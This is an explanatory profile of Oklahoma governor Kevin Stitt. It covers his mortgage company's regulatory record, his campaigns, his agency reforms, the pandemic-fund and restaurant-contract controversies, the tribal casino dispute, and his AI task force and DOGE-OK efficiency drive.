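# Kevin Stitt: from mortgage executive to Oklahoma governor and chair of the National Governors Association

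## Gateway Mortgage and the 2018 campaign

Kevin Stitt is a Republican businessman who has governed Oklahoma since January 2019. He chaired the National Governors Association (NGA), a bipartisan group of the governors of the 55 US states, territories and commonwealths, from July 2025 to August 2026. He worked in mortgage lending before taking office and promised to run the state more like a company. He later developed this into a programme for using technology and AI in state agencies. He has opposed a federal ban on state AI laws.

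### From book sales to a national lender

Stitt earned an accounting degree from Oklahoma State University in 1996. As a student, he spent four summers selling educational books door to door for the Southwestern Company. In *Reigniting the American Dream*, an essay he wrote as NGA chair, Stitt describes earning more than $20,000 over thirteen homesick weeks in Napoleon, Ohio, and says that by graduation he had 50 students working for him. He also recalls a list of life goals from college, on which starting a business was number three and becoming governor was number eight. He crossed out becoming governor because it seemed too big.

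Stitt founded Gateway Mortgage in Tulsa in 2000 with, by his own account, "$1,000 and a computer". The Office of the Governor of Oklahoma repeats the figure in *About Governor Kevin Stitt*.

A mortgage originator finds borrowers, checks their finances and the value of the house, and lends them the money. Gateway was not a bank and had no deposits to lend. Such a lender cannot wait thirty years to be repaid, so it sells each loan soon after making it and lends the proceeds again. The Center for Public Integrity (2009), a nonprofit investigative newsroom, explained the federal government's part in this cycle. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans to people with small down payments or weak credit. Lenders bundle those loans into securities, and a second agency, Ginnie Mae, guarantees payments to investors. The guarantee makes the securities easy to sell, which brings in cash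 for new loans. Many originators also keep the "servicing", collecting the monthly payments for a fee on behalf of whoever now owns the loan.

The buyer of a mortgage relies on the originator's records of the borrower and the house, so false paperwork harms the buyer. Each state also licenses mortgage lenders separately, so a company that expands across the country must answer to dozens of regulators.

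The 2008 financial crisis nearly ended the business. Stitt writes that about 10,000 mortgage companies closed and that Gateway survived by changing its business model, though he does not describe the change. The crash left room for firms that could make government-backed loans. Ginnie Mae had backed 4% of new mortgages a few years earlier. The Center for Public Integrity reported that by late 2009 it backed nearly 20%, and that dozens of smaller lenders had sought the agency's approval. Gateway was among the approved firms.

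Gateway grew quickly after that. Its annual lending first passed $1 billion in 2012, according to Gateway Mortgage Group (2013), and $1.5 billion a year later, when it had more than 60 offices. The trade publication Mortgage Daily put the total at $4.9 billion for 2016 and $5.5 billion for 2017, with production rising every year since at least 2009. For 2018, Gateway Mortgage Group (2019) reported $6.1 billion across more than 29,000 loans, or about $210,000 each. The company then had 1,169 staff and licences in 40 states and the District of Columbia. (Campaign coverage often said 41 states, presumably counting the District.) These are mostly the company's own numbers, but they are consistent and support the claim that Stitt built a large business from a very small one.

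Stitt stepped back from Gateway more gradually than he sometimes suggested. Gateway Mortgage Group (2018) announced that Stephen Curry, a former Bank of America executive, would become chief executive on 1 August 2018, four weeks before the Republican runoff, while Stitt stayed on as chairman. When Stitt told reporters after a Tulsa rally that he had "totally stepped down", the television station News 9's *Truth Test* called the statement false because he was still chairman and owner. His later essay says he took 18 months off from the company to campaign, but he kept the chief executive's title for about the first year of his candidacy.

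By then Gateway was turning itself into a bank. It had agreed to merge with Farmers Exchange Bank, a small lender in northwest Oklahoma, and American Banker's *Okla community bank to sell to large mortgage lender* reported that Stitt would become the bank's nonexecutive chairman. A governor with a stake in a state-chartered bank has a conflict of interest. KGOU's *Stitt Unveils Plan To Address Potential Business Conflicts* (2019) reported that, days before taking office, Stitt asked the state's attorney general to review his plan for stepping away from the company and to approve a conflict-of-interest policy for his family's investments. The merger closed on 6 May 2019. Gateway First Bank (2019) described the merged bank as one of Oklahoma's ten largest, with $1.2 billion in assets and more than 1,200 employees.

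### What the regulators found

Stitt's rivals in 2018 searched Gateway's past for problems and found a fair number. Most were consent orders, settlements in which a company accepts a regulator's terms, often without admitting fault. KGOU's *Records Show Stitt Signed Document That Failed To Disclose Disciplinary Actions* (2018), a story by the nonprofit newsroom Oklahoma Watch, reported such orders in eight states between 2005 and 2011. Most concerned Gateway's own failure to register or brokers who made loans without a licence, but a few were more serious.

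In Illinois, the state banking agency investigated a Gateway loan originator over an alleged real estate, appraisal and mortgage fraud scheme, and issued an order to revoke the company's licence. Gateway fired the employee, appealed, and kept its licence under a consent order with a $10,000 fine and a period of probation. News 9 (2018) reported in August that Illinois had revoked the licence, but the Associated Press (2018), which reviewed the state's action while checking a Democratic advertisement, found that the appeal had prevented the revocation.

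Georgia's regulators took the strongest action, barring Gateway permanently from the state's mortgage business in December 2009 and Stitt personally for five years. They reported finding false statements and misrepresentations to lenders and a failure to keep the required journal of loan transactions. In *Attorney: Stitt Not Directly Involved In Gateway's "Misrepresentations" In Georgia Deal* (Krehbiel, 2018), Gateway's general counsel, Scott Gesell, said a routine examination in 2008 had found violations by staff in the Georgia office, mainly inadequate background checks and misstatements about whether buyers would live in the homes they were mortgaging. (Lenders usually offer better terms on owner-occupied homes.) Gesell said none of the findings involved Stitt.

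That may well be right, but it does not clear him altogether, since a regulator can hold an owner responsible for a branch without finding that he took part in what it did. Georgia was the only state to sanction Stitt himself. Neither he nor Gateway admitted wrongdoing, and the company contributed $2,000 to the group that maintains the national licensing system for lenders. In June 2018, the month of the Republican primary, Georgia replaced the permanent ban with an eight-year ban that ran from the original signing and had therefore already expired. Gateway had filed documents to support the change, but Georgia law keeps them confidential. Stitt's campaign said that he had agreed to the first order too quickly and that the state may have lacked the authority to ban a company permanently, according to KGOU's *Stitt's Mortgage Firm Failed To Tell Regulators Of Past Problems* (2018).

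The Wisconsin penalty was small, but the case comes closest to Stitt's own conduct. Gateway applied for a licence there in July 2008 and answered "no" when asked whether any regulator had ever disciplined it. Wisconsin officials then found orders from Nebraska, North Carolina and Mississippi. When they asked for a full list, Gateway sent three, and the officials found a fourth, a Nebraska order from 2006. The company paid $4,000 and got its licence in January 2009. Nine years later the campaign called the omission a clerical error and said someone had ticked the wrong box. Oklahoma Watch then obtained the background form, which had 20 boxes, all marked "No", and Stitt's signature in two places. He had also signed the Mississippi settlement about a month before the application, and the more recent Nebraska and North Carolina ones within the previous year. The campaign then called the omission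 an old "process error" and said the company had centralised its licensing in 2012 and had no such mishaps since. Carelessness is still a possible explanation, since a chief executive signs many forms, but Stitt would have to have been careless as well as a clerk.

The most quotable attack on Gateway came from a December 2009 headline in the online publication Business Insider, which named the company among the "15 shadiest mortgage lenders" with government backing. The list used data from the Center for Public Integrity and was based on the compare ratio, which compares the default rate on a lender's FHA loans with that of other lenders in the same area. The blogger Mish reproduced the figures in *GMAC at the Forefront of Ginnie Mae's Troubled Issuers*. Gateway's default rate was 11.9% and its ratio was 198%, meaning its loans defaulted at almost twice the local rate. The FHA's commissioner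 regarded a ratio of 150% as a sign of a problem lender, and 200% was grounds for suspension.

Curry conceded to the Associated Press that the performance "may have been worse than average" but rejected the word "shady". He had a point, because a default rate measures how loans turned out and cannot show that anybody lied. Nancy Titus-Piersma, an Oklahoma State University professor, defended Gateway more broadly, saying it was no different from the rest of the industry at the time. The ratio is evidence against that, because it compares Gateway with lenders in the same places during the same crash, and Gateway did much worse.

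Another case, from California, cannot be put down to the crisis because it concerned later loans. The state lets a lender charge interest for no more than one day before the loan money goes out. The California Department of Business Oversight's *Order to Refund Excessive Per Diem Interest Charges* (2018) found that Gateway had "willfully" charged for longer, and ordered refunds on loans going back to June 2013. Stitt was chief executive for nearly all of that period. The department served its papers on 22 August 2018, six days before the runoff. Under the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2019), signed about two weeks after Stitt became governor, Gateway paid a $37,200 penalty. It had already refunded borrowers with 10% interest and adopted new procedures, and it kept its licences. The money was trivial for a company of that size.

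### The race for governor

Governor Mary Fallin, a Republican, had served two terms and could not run again. Stitt entered the race to succeed her in July 2017 with no political experience and little name recognition; a January 2018 poll had him at 3% among Republicans. He caught up by visiting all 77 counties and putting his own money into the campaign. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Mortgage Exec Wins Oklahoma Governor Primary*, he lent his campaign nearly $3.3 million, about half of the $6.5 million it took in before the runoff. His runoff opponent, former Oklahoma City mayor Mick Cornett, had raised about half as much in total.

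In the ten-candidate primary on 26 June, Cornett led with 29.3% and Stitt came second with 24.4%, only 2,494 votes ahead of the lieutenant governor, Todd Lamb. Oklahoma holds a runoff between the top two when nobody wins a majority, and Stitt beat Cornett in the runoff on 28 August with 54.6%. The Cook Political Report rated the general election a toss-up. In November, Stitt defeated the Democrat Drew Edmondson, a former state attorney general, by 54.3% to 42.2% and carried 73 counties.

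Stitt constantly cited his business record, his main qualification. He called himself the only job creator in the race with proven business experience. The News on 6 report *OK GOP Gubernatorial Candidates Argue Over Trump Support* quotes him as saying in an August debate, "We have to run government more like a business." He added that an outsider from the private sector should "change the accountability". When Fallin endorsed him in the autumn, his campaign replied that it had not asked for her support and that he meant to change the structure of state government.

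Stitt's goal was for Oklahoma to rank "top 10" in job growth, education and infrastructure, and Top Ten has been his slogan ever since. He had used the same measure in business. In June 2017, a month before he announced his candidacy, Gateway Mortgage Group (2017) quoted him on its aim of becoming "a top 10 mortgage lender in the nation". Anyone can check such a political promise, at least where a ranking exists and people agree on which one to use, but it leaves open how the state would improve its rankings.

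Stitt made Gateway's regulatory record part of his pitch. He told a press conference that the company had paid for "minor infractions in a couple of states". Wisconsin brings Oklahoma Watch's count of eight states to nine, and a permanent ban is hard to call minor. Stitt also said that he held people accountable and fixed mistakes when he found them, and that he would do "the same thing with state government". Gateway did fire employees in several of these cases, which partly supports his claim, but a governor of Oklahoma in 2018 had much less power to fire state employees.

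### The office he won

Oklahoma's constitution bars a governor from a third term, so Stitt had eight years at most, ending in January 2027. Voters separately elect the attorney general, the treasurer, the schools superintendent and several other executive officers, none of whom answers to the governor.

The bigger obstacle was that part-time boards ran several of the largest agencies, including those responsible for prisons, roads, mental health and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each board hired its agency's director, and only the board could dismiss them. Governors chose many of the board members, but usually for staggered terms, so a new governor started out with a predecessor's appointees. The governor did appoint the director of the Office of Management and Enterprise Services (OMES), the central agency for budget, purchasing, personnel and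 information technology. Stitt could also name a cabinet secretary to oversee each area of government, but a secretary could not fire a director who worked for a board. Stitt asked the legislature to change this system as soon as he took office, and in 2019 it gave him the power to hire and fire the heads of five agencies.

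## The first term and re-election, 2019 to 2022

Stitt signed the five bills on 13 March 2019, two months after his inauguration. They gave him direct control of the agencies for prisons, Medicaid, transportation, juvenile justice and mental health. The Oklahoma governor's office (2019) called these the state's five largest agencies, which was an exaggeration. In a later progress report, which the blog Muskogee Politico reposted, Stitt counted them among the 12 largest. Voters had already put the Department of Human Services, which is several times the size of the juvenile agency, under the governor's control in 2012.

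### The bargain with the legislature

The agencies kept their boards, but with nine seats each. The governor fills five, the speaker of the House two and the leader of the Senate two. Members now serve at will instead of for staggered terms. NonDoc (2019), an Oklahoma news site, reported that the signing effectively removed 40 board members, though officials expected to reappoint several.

Legislators gained the board seats. The Senate also confirms each director, and a two-thirds vote in both chambers can remove one. Senate leader Greg Treat argued in the Oklahoma Senate's *Governor Stitt, House and Senate leadership announce agency accountability legislation* that the old system divided the executive branch against itself.

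Stitt told the Associated Press (2019) that the agencies had "kind of run amok a little bit". The House Democratic leader, Emily Virgin, replied that the plan was about acquiring power and would lead to political patronage. At the signing, Stitt complained that Democrats had not supported the bills and said of the state's problem, "We haven't defined success." The law professor Andrew Spiropoulos gave Stitt's position some support in Public Radio Tulsa's *Turnover, scandals have some rethinking governor's power boost* (2024), saying that numerous bipartisan studies had found Oklahoma's executive too weak to run the government.

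The legislature also set up its own watchdog, the Legislative Office of Fiscal Transparency (LOFT). Stitt approved it on 24 May, according to LegiScan's *OK SB1* (2019). LOFT was not among the published terms of the March agreement, but it gave legislators a way to check the agencies that the governor now controlled. Until then, they had depended on those agencies for information about budgets and programmes. LOFT replaced a commission whose members the governor had helped to appoint.

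The Legislative Office of Fiscal Transparency (LOFT) has a staff of about a dozen and a budget of $1.7 million a year to examine around $22 billion in total state spending, according to its *'Not here to seek glory'* (2022). By September 2022 it had published 17 reports with more than 200 recommendations. Legislators had put some of these into 21 bills, seven of which had become law. Cyndi Munson, a Democratic member of its oversight committee, said the choice of agencies felt arbitrary and asked whether politics played a part. But Republicans created the office and led both chambers, so it is hard to attribute its two most damaging reports on Stitt, a fellow Republican, to partisanship.

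### Managers from business

Stitt appointed John Budd, a former executive of the Sonic restaurant chain, as the state's chief operating officer and head of OMES. David Ostrowe, who owned fast-food franchises, became secretary of digital transformation and administration, responsible for moving paper forms and ageing computer systems online. Steven Harpe, a former chief information officer of Gateway Mortgage, took over OMES in 2020, became chief operating officer in 2021 and moved to the Department of Corrections in October 2022.

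Stitt put general management experience ahead of knowledge of a particular agency, according to Spiropoulos, and that caused friction with staff and legislators. In Harpe's last move, for example, he replaced Scott Crow, who had joined the prison system in 1996 and worked his way up to director. Harpe earned $275,000 a year, compared with Crow's $185,000. Stitt said he usually asked recruits from the private sector to commit to only two years, and by January 2024 corrections, Medicaid and juvenile affairs had each had three directors since 2018. Andy Moore, founder of the civic education group Let's Fix This, thought the laws had given Stitt directors who shared his plans, as he had hoped, but that there was less accountability because those who disagreed with him were soon gone.

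The most visible product of the digital programme was Service Oklahoma, which the legislature created in 2022 to combine driver licensing with vehicle titles and registration. Two separate agencies had handled these before. Service Oklahoma began work that November, so its results belong mostly to the second term. LOFT later chose its licensing process and waiting times for review.

The cost of central administration rose in the meantime. According to a summary by the Levin Center, which studies legislative oversight, an April 2023 report on OMES found that annual appropriations to the agency had tripled to $164 million for the 2024 fiscal year, and that the fees it collected from other agencies had risen by 285% to $52.4 million. The pandemic, poor long-term planning and a heavier reliance on contractors all contributed to the increase. These figures don't account for any savings a central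 technology office may have produced elsewhere, but the cost was large for a governor who had promised leaner government.

### The pandemic money

Much of the money for new technology came from the federal government. Oklahoma's state government received $1.26 billion under the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020. Stitt appointed a team led by Budd, budget secretary Mike Mazzei and transportation secretary Tim Gatz to distribute it, and made the final decisions himself. Legislators had an advisory committee but no vote on the projects.

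LOFT praised the team for getting grants quickly to cities and counties, and for its handling of grants to small businesses. KGOU's *Pandemic Federal Funds Were Used On Oklahoma Technology Needs* (2021) described in detail LOFT's criticism of how the team chose other projects. LOFT called the process "highly subjective". One criterion on the scoring sheet was whether a project was a "major priority of the Stitt administration". In an April 2020 email, Mazzei had urged agencies' finance officers to be "aggressive and creative" in claiming expenses.

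About $148.7 million, nearly 12% of the total, went to OMES for technology projects. Agencies had wanted some of this equipment for years, but the state budget had not paid for it. The spending may still have been proper, because a system that was merely desirable in 2019 could become necessary once offices closed. But the relief money was for needs created by the pandemic, so requests that predated it need more justification than a scoring sheet. LOFT also found that $100 million for the unemployment insurance fund had arrived too late to prevent a tax increase on employers. Public Radio Tulsa (2021) reported another complaint that the state had missed chances to invest in testing and contact tracing.

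In the Oklahoma governor's office's *LOFT Response*, Stitt's spokesman called legislative oversight "a critical government function", but a letter from the administration's relief team called the report "agenda-driven" and said it belittled monumental accomplishments. Officials insisted they had documents to justify all the spending. LOFT replied that it had asked for records and received incomplete data, in some cases with only a note that the documentation would follow.

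Later reviews partly settled the point about documents, and not in Stitt's favour. KGOU (2023) reported that the state auditor, Cindy Byrd, had found about $30 million in questionable pandemic spending, which taxpayers might have to repay. *Desk Review of the State of Oklahoma's Use of Coronavirus Relief Fund* (Harker, 2024) reported that an accounting firm hired by the US Treasury's inspector general had examined 28 transactions and questioned $35.6 million. The firm rated the risk that Oklahoma had used funds improperly as high.

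Almost all of that sum, $35.5 million, lacked adequate support; the accountants judged only $75,926 to be ineligible. They had picked the transactions partly for signs of trouble, so the failure rate cannot be applied to the whole $1.26 billion. The larger contracts they checked followed the rules. State officials promised to supply more documents or substitute other eligible expenses. The review is therefore strong evidence of bad record-keeping but only weak evidence of misuse. Still, four years after the money arrived, the state had not produced the paperwork that the administration said it had in 2021.

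Before the audits came out, the legislature required agencies to get its approval before using federal relief in ways that would create future costs for the state. When a second relief law brought Oklahoma another $1.87 billion, according to the Oklahoma City Free Press' *Auditor*, lawmakers vetted the projects themselves.

### The restaurant contract

The other case was much smaller, but it did Stitt more harm because it was easy to understand. In April 2019 he hired Jerry Winchester, a former oil and gas executive, to run the Department of Tourism and Recreation. A 2018 law signed by Fallin had given the governor control of the department and made its supervising commission advisory. In early 2020 the department hired Swadley's, an Oklahoma City barbecue chain, to renovate and run restaurants in six state parks under the name Foggy Bottom Kitchen.

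Swadley's was the only bidder. The state agreed to cover the restaurants' losses and pay management fees to the company, which also oversaw the building work. LOFT's director, Mike Jackson, told legislators that the company added charges of 5% to 35% to virtually every construction invoice. The Associated Press' *Watchdog* (2022) reported his estimate of $16.7 million for the whole project. Two contract amendments added $12.4 million of that, which is the better-known figure, and both approved money that the department had already spent. LOFT called the $12.4 million a loss to taxpayers, but "overrun" would be more accurate, since the parks did get renovated restaurants.

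Winchester defended the deal at a hearing on 31 March 2022. He said that the department had approached at least 25 operators for these remote sites and that only Swadley's would take them on (NonDoc, 2022). By his figures, the restaurants lost $564,000 under state management in 2019 and $529,000 under Swadley's in 2021. Even if those figures are right, cutting the annual loss by $35,000 is a poor return on millions of dollars of investment. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the $2.1 million that the state paid the company to cover losses. Ryan Martinez, a Republican legislator who had run restaurants himself, did not believe that operators would turn down a contract with no risk of loss.

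The department also disputed LOFT's total, telling The Frontier, a nonprofit newsroom, that it had spent $13.3 million. But Winchester admitted he did not know whether his staff had verified outside suppliers' costs before paying Swadley's invoices.

Matt Pinnell, the lieutenant governor and Stitt's tourism secretary, told NonDoc (2022) that the contract would change. Within weeks the state had cancelled it and sued the company, and Winchester had resigned. Stitt said "we're committed to getting to the bottom of this" and that protecting taxpayers came first (Insurance Journal, 2022). The criminal case lasted until October 2026, when the chain's owner, Brent Swadley, received a suspended sentence for six felony convictions (Berg, 2026, *Man convicted in 'Foggy Bottom' restaurant scheme gets suspended sentence*). He must pay $1.2 million (Wheeler, 2026, *Swadley to pay $1.2 million, serve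 no more jail time*).

The conviction supports the view that a contractor cheated the state, but it does not explain why nobody in the department stopped him. Julia Kirt, a Democratic senator, blamed the governor's control of directors and pointed out that the tourism commission had last met in January 2020, before any of the disputed spending. An old-style board might have missed the problem too, but under the new system no board had the power to ask about it.

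Legislators have since taken back some of the powers they gave Stitt. In 2023 they overrode his veto so that he would no longer make every appointment to the turnpike board, and in 2025 they fired his mental health commissioner, Allie Friesen, over his objections. KGOU's *Bills seek to clawback powers given Oklahoma governor* (2026) described two more bills, which would let boards choose the tourism and mental health directors again under the next governor. Treat, who had left the Senate leadership by then, still defended the original decision to give the governor these powers.

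### The casino dispute

Stitt also tried to renegotiate the state's casino compacts with tribes, which he saw as outdated. Federal law requires these agreements for tribal casinos to offer slot machines and many table games. The state may not tax the casinos, but the tribes pay it a share of the revenue in return for exclusive rights. Under the standard compact, which voters approved in 2004, that share averaged about 6% and brought in nearly $150 million a year, mostly for public schools.

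In July 2019 Stitt, a Cherokee citizen, announced that the tribal gaming compacts would expire on 1 January 2020. He sought fees of 13% to 25%, arguing that the casinos had grown into a mature industry and that tribes in other states paid more. The tribes replied that the compacts renewed automatically. His secretary of Native American affairs, Lisa Johnson Billy, a citizen of the Chickasaw Nation, resigned that December over what she called "unnecessary conflict". The Cherokee, Chickasaw and Choctaw nations sued on 31 December.

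The case depended on one clause, which renewed the compacts for 15 years if the state had allowed others to offer electronic gaming. State regulators had licensed electronic gaming at racetracks. On 28 July 2020 a federal judge, Timothy DeGiusti, ruled that this met the condition, so the compacts had renewed on their old terms. Stitt's argument about a fair price may have had merit, but it relied on the compacts having expired.

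He had meanwhile signed separate compacts with the Comanche Nation and the Otoe-Missouria Tribe that allowed sports betting, which state law did not allow. Treat and the House speaker, Charles McCall, who had negotiated the 2019 appointment laws with him, took him to court. A week before the federal ruling, the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that those compacts were invalid because a governor cannot override a law that the legislature has passed.

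### The 2022 election

Stitt won the Republican primary in June 2022 with 69% of the vote. His Democratic opponent was Joy Hofmeister, the elected schools superintendent, who had been a Republican until October 2021 and had clashed with him over masks in schools. Several polls in October showed her tied or ahead. Stitt won on 8 November by 55.5% to 41.8%, increasing his margin from 12.1 points in 2018 to 13.7.

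Stitt's win was still the weakest result of any Republican running statewide in Oklahoma that year. He lost the counties that contain Oklahoma City, Tulsa and Norman, all of which had voted for Donald Trump in 2020. The only Democrat who did better than Hofmeister was Jena Nelson, who ran for schools superintendent against Ryan Walters, Stitt's education secretary.

Explanations for the wide margin centred on party. Oklahoma is heavily Republican, Trump had endorsed Stitt, and Republicans tied Hofmeister to an unpopular Democratic president. Party does not explain why Stitt ran behind other Republicans on the same ballot, which commentators attributed to his disputes. The leaders of five large tribes, including the three that had first sued him, jointly endorsed Hofmeister in October. She campaigned in rural areas against his support for spending public money on private schooling, and groups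 that did not name their donors paid for months of advertisements against him. A $5 billion turnpike plan had angered residents around Norman. The county results do not show how much each of these causes mattered, but Stitt carried all but three of the 77 counties, which suggests that the schools argument moved fewer rural voters than Hofmeister needed.

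## AI and the drive to shrink state government, 2023 to 2026

Stitt began his second term in January 2023 with about as many state employees as when he first took office, despite the new directors and the move to online services. AI seemed to offer a way to do the same work with fewer people.

State officials had already tried AI on a few small jobs. Their slides for a legislative study, the Oklahoma Senate's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), list a chatbot, software that reads invoices for the state's tobacco settlement trust, and a trial of image recognition at the transportation department.

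### The AI task force

On 25 September 2023 Stitt created the Governor's Task Force on Emerging Technologies. He said that businesses were already using AI to become more efficient, and that government could use it to "root out inefficiencies and duplicate regulations" (Oklahoma Governor's Office, *Governor Stitt Announces AI Task Force*, 2023).

His formal instructions were more cautious. In *Executive Order 2023-24*, Stitt (2023) told the task force to identify risks before agencies deployed AI widely. He asked for principles and for rules on how agencies should handle data, build and test AI models, monitor them for bias and security flaws, and keep humans in control. He also requested advice on training workers, improving services and making government more efficient, but the order did not mention cutting jobs.

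Joe McIntosh, the state's chief information officer, chaired Stitt's eleven-member task force. Its members also included Pinnell, the lieutenant governor; John Suter, the secretary of operations and government efficiency; and the heads of the commerce department, the state science and technology agency and the public college system. The leaders of the two legislative chambers could attend or send someone. Stitt chose the other three members for their expertise in fields such as business, privacy or ethics, and reserved no seat for a representative of state employees.

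The task force had until 31 December, just over three months, to report to Stitt and the legislature. The director of every agency under Stitt's authority had to pick one employee to become an AI expert and submit the name by 1 November. The order provided no money or training for these employees.

### From 21% to 13%

The task force wrote one strategy for state agencies and another for businesses, and Stitt announced the results in late January 2024. The case for fewer government jobs was based on the labour market. Federal, state and local government together employed about 21% of Oklahoma's workers. Unemployment was about 3.2%, and the task force counted 65,000 unemployed people and 100,000 vacancies. It concluded that government was "crowding out" private employers, an economist's term for public activity that uses resources businesses would otherwise have used. If AI took over repetitive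 tasks, some public employees could move to companies short of staff.

Greene Barrett's *Oklahoma Job Shift*, an article on a public management website, quotes Stitt's press release as saying that "the ideal percentage would be closer to 13%". Going from 21% to 13% means eliminating about 38% of government jobs, close to the 40% cut reported in StateScoop's *Oklahoma AI task force recommends government workforce reduction in final report*. The task force proposed that "digital employees", AI systems that do a job's routine work, should answer enquiries on government websites and replace call centre staff.

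Stitt had no power to cut most of these jobs. If 65,000 unemployed people made up 3.2% of the labour force, the labour force was about 2 million, and 8% of that is roughly 160,000 jobs. State agencies had about 31,000 employees, not counting public colleges. Abolishing all of those jobs would have lowered the 21% by only about one and a half percentage points. Schools, cities, counties, colleges and federal employers such as Tinker Air Force Base accounted for nearly all the rest.

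The proposed cut was also far larger than the shortage it was meant to relieve. Those 160,000 people would have joined 65,000 unemployed Oklahomans looking for work, and there were only 100,000 vacancies.

Stitt did not explain in his statement why he chose 13%. It may simply be the result of cutting 21% by 40%, which leaves 12.6%. In that case, it is not an estimate of how many public employees a state needs, and the argument depends on where the 40% came from. StateScoop reported that the task force had modelled its recommendations partly on Japan, which began automating work in the 1980s and where each robot could do the work of three employees.

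That comparison cannot support a 40% cut. Even if one machine does the work of three people, the effect on total employment depends on how many people do work a machine can take over. Japan's robots of that period mostly repeated physical tasks in factories. The 21% includes teachers, police officers and prison guards, whose jobs are very different from assembly-line or call-centre work.

Later figures from Stitt's own administration make 13% look even less realistic. According to *DOGE-OK Report* (Nuttle, 2025), prepared with OMES for a later efficiency drive, Oklahoma had 231 state and local employees for every 10,000 residents, near the middle of the 18 states listed. Texas had 209, and Michigan had the fewest, at 184. A 38% cut would leave Oklahoma with about 143, far below any state listed. These figures exclude federal workers, so they don't match the 21% exactly.

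The task force had a much better case for automating routine enquiries. An AI system can answer common questions at any hour and shorten waiting times, and a state can measure the results. The savings would justify a chatbot but not the removal of almost two in five public employees.

### Safeguards and what came of them

The task force asked for human oversight of AI systems and proper data storage. It said AI should "respect and enhance human rights, dignity, and values" (OK Business Voice, *Gov. Stitt's AI task force releases recommendations, precautions for implementing AI*, 2024).

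The Governor's Task Force on Emerging Technologies' *Artificial Intelligence Supplemental Strategy to Support Businesses in Oklahoma* (2023) recommended letting people opt out of automated decisions and deal with a human instead. It also recommended that each state agency keep a five-year plan for using AI responsibly. The opt-out would limit how many jobs an agency could cut, because someone would have to serve the people who used it.

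For businesses, the task force described "digital" full-time employees that existing staff would learn to supervise, and said training would help people keep their jobs. For government, however, Stitt spoke of "cutting redundant positions and replacing some positions with AI technology".

KRMG's *Gov. Stitt says Oklahoma could become "AI capital of the nation"* listed five recommendations for state agencies. The first was to create leadership posts, including a chief AI officer. Oklahoma Voice's *How can Oklahoma address artificial intelligence* described this officer as a senior adviser to the governor and agencies, responsible for managing the risks of AI and promoting its use. StateScoop reported that the task force wanted such officers inside individual agencies. The second recommendation was an oversight committee with members from all three branches of government. The other three were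 to create more task forces on economic development, digital employees and recruiting skilled workers.

Oklahoma eventually got a chief AI officer, Tai Phan, according to *Issue #7* of The Inference (Birdwell and Æ, 2026), a newsletter from a company that has proposed AI legislation to Oklahoma lawmakers. On 26 March 2026 Phan published a standard for state employees' use of AI. It requires training and the chief information officer's approval, and employees can lose their jobs for mishandling data. OMES had written a usage standard in 2023, so agencies had some rules in the meantime.

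The State of Oklahoma's *AI Guidance for State Organizations* now offers staff a policy, training and a form for proposing AI projects. It describes AI as a way to "augment the workforce", a gentler aim than the one Stitt announced in 2024. So the state has acted on the leadership, training and ethics recommendations, but it is less clear whether the oversight committee or the three further task forces ever existed. State agencies had more staff in both 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, despite the promised fall in employment.

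### DOGE-OK

In his State of the State address on 3 February 2025, Stitt said he had been telling his cabinet secretaries and agency directors for years to reduce staff, and he committed to leaving office with fewer state employees than in 2019. On the same day, *Executive Order 2025-04* (Stitt, 2025) created the Oklahoma Division of Government Efficiency (DOGE-OK) inside OMES and set it to expire on 4 July 2026.

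Stitt modelled DOGE-OK on President Trump's new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, which went on to cut tens of thousands of federal jobs. DOGE-OK was much weaker. It could examine agencies' budgets and unclassified records and recommend cuts, but it could not itself dismiss staff or cancel contracts. Each agency had to name an existing employee as its DOGE-OK coordinator.

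An unpaid adviser from the business community led the work and reported directly to Stitt. Stitt chose Marc Nuttle, an attorney and political and economic adviser from Norman, KGOU reported in *Stitt taps new Oklahoma DOGE leader, data shows flat state employment*. Nuttle had worked on Ronald Reagan's and Pat Buchanan's presidential campaigns and coordinated fundraising for Stitt's inauguration, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Governor's DOGE-OK initiative takes shape ahead of reporting deadline*, a story by The Frontier.

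Stitt's order required the adviser to be "dedicated to President Trump's vision" for federal regulation and budgets. An OMES email that The Frontier also obtained applied the same requirement to the coordinators, though they were ordinary state employees whose job was to find unused phone lines.

Agencies reported their own savings by sending projects to OMES, which tried to check them with the people concerned and then sorted them into four stages. "In the Hangar" projects were ideas without a plan, and "Ready for Takeoff" projects had clear goals but no detailed plan. "Inflight" projects were under way and expected to save money within 12 months, and "Landed" projects had saved money or were about to. The DOGE-OK website listed only the last two groups, so the published savings could include money that an agency had not yet saved. They could also include savings from projects that had started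 in 2024, before DOGE-OK existed.

OMES also asked for ideas, and by 21 March 2025 it had received 347 responses from employees in 45 agencies, including 101 from the Department of Human Services, plus 89 suggestions from the public.

DOGE-OK's savings totals rose quickly. On 10 March, Hetrick (2025), in *4 ways DOGE-OK is cutting government waste in Oklahoma*, reported projected savings of $818,000 from purchase audits, fewer phones, energy efficiency and automated lawnmowers. By 11 April the figure was $19.4 million, according to *Governor Stitt Praises Efforts to Eliminate Waste and Modernize State Government* (Oklahoma Governor's Office, 2025). Two weeks later, *DOGE-OK Provides Update on Ongoing Efforts to Streamline State Government* (Oklahoma Governor's Office, 2025) put it at $51.9 million. A 12 May update under the same title raised it to $65,703,642.67, which appears to be the latest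 total the office has announced.

Reporting the total to the cent makes it look more precise than it is, because it combines different kinds of savings. Some are real reductions in yearly bills. The Department of Human Services negotiated $10 a month off each of its wireless phones, saving $780,000 a year, and the mental health department cut its mobile devices from 732 to 550, saving $108,000 a year.

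The transportation department contributed a different kind of saving, $12.9 million in one-time future spending that it hopes to avoid. This was about a fifth of the May total. Many of the department's maintenance buildings are more than 50 years old, and replacing one costs an average of $4.2 million. The department plans to combine some of them instead of replacing each one, which may be sensible management.

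The largest project on OnConcourse's *Oklahoma Division of Government Efficiency*, a spending portal that gets some dates wrong, was at the turnpike authority. In March 2026 the portal credited the authority with $18 million for reducing the number of days with active roadworks in 2024, though some of that benefit may have gone to drivers. The second-largest project, $7.6 million at the state lottery, did involve cutting staff.

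The federal DOGE had trouble with its totals too. *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined the $110 billion in savings listed on the federal website and found that some estimates were wrong or lacked supporting evidence. That does not show that Oklahoma's figures are wrong, but an independent audit of them would be more useful than another update from the governor's office.

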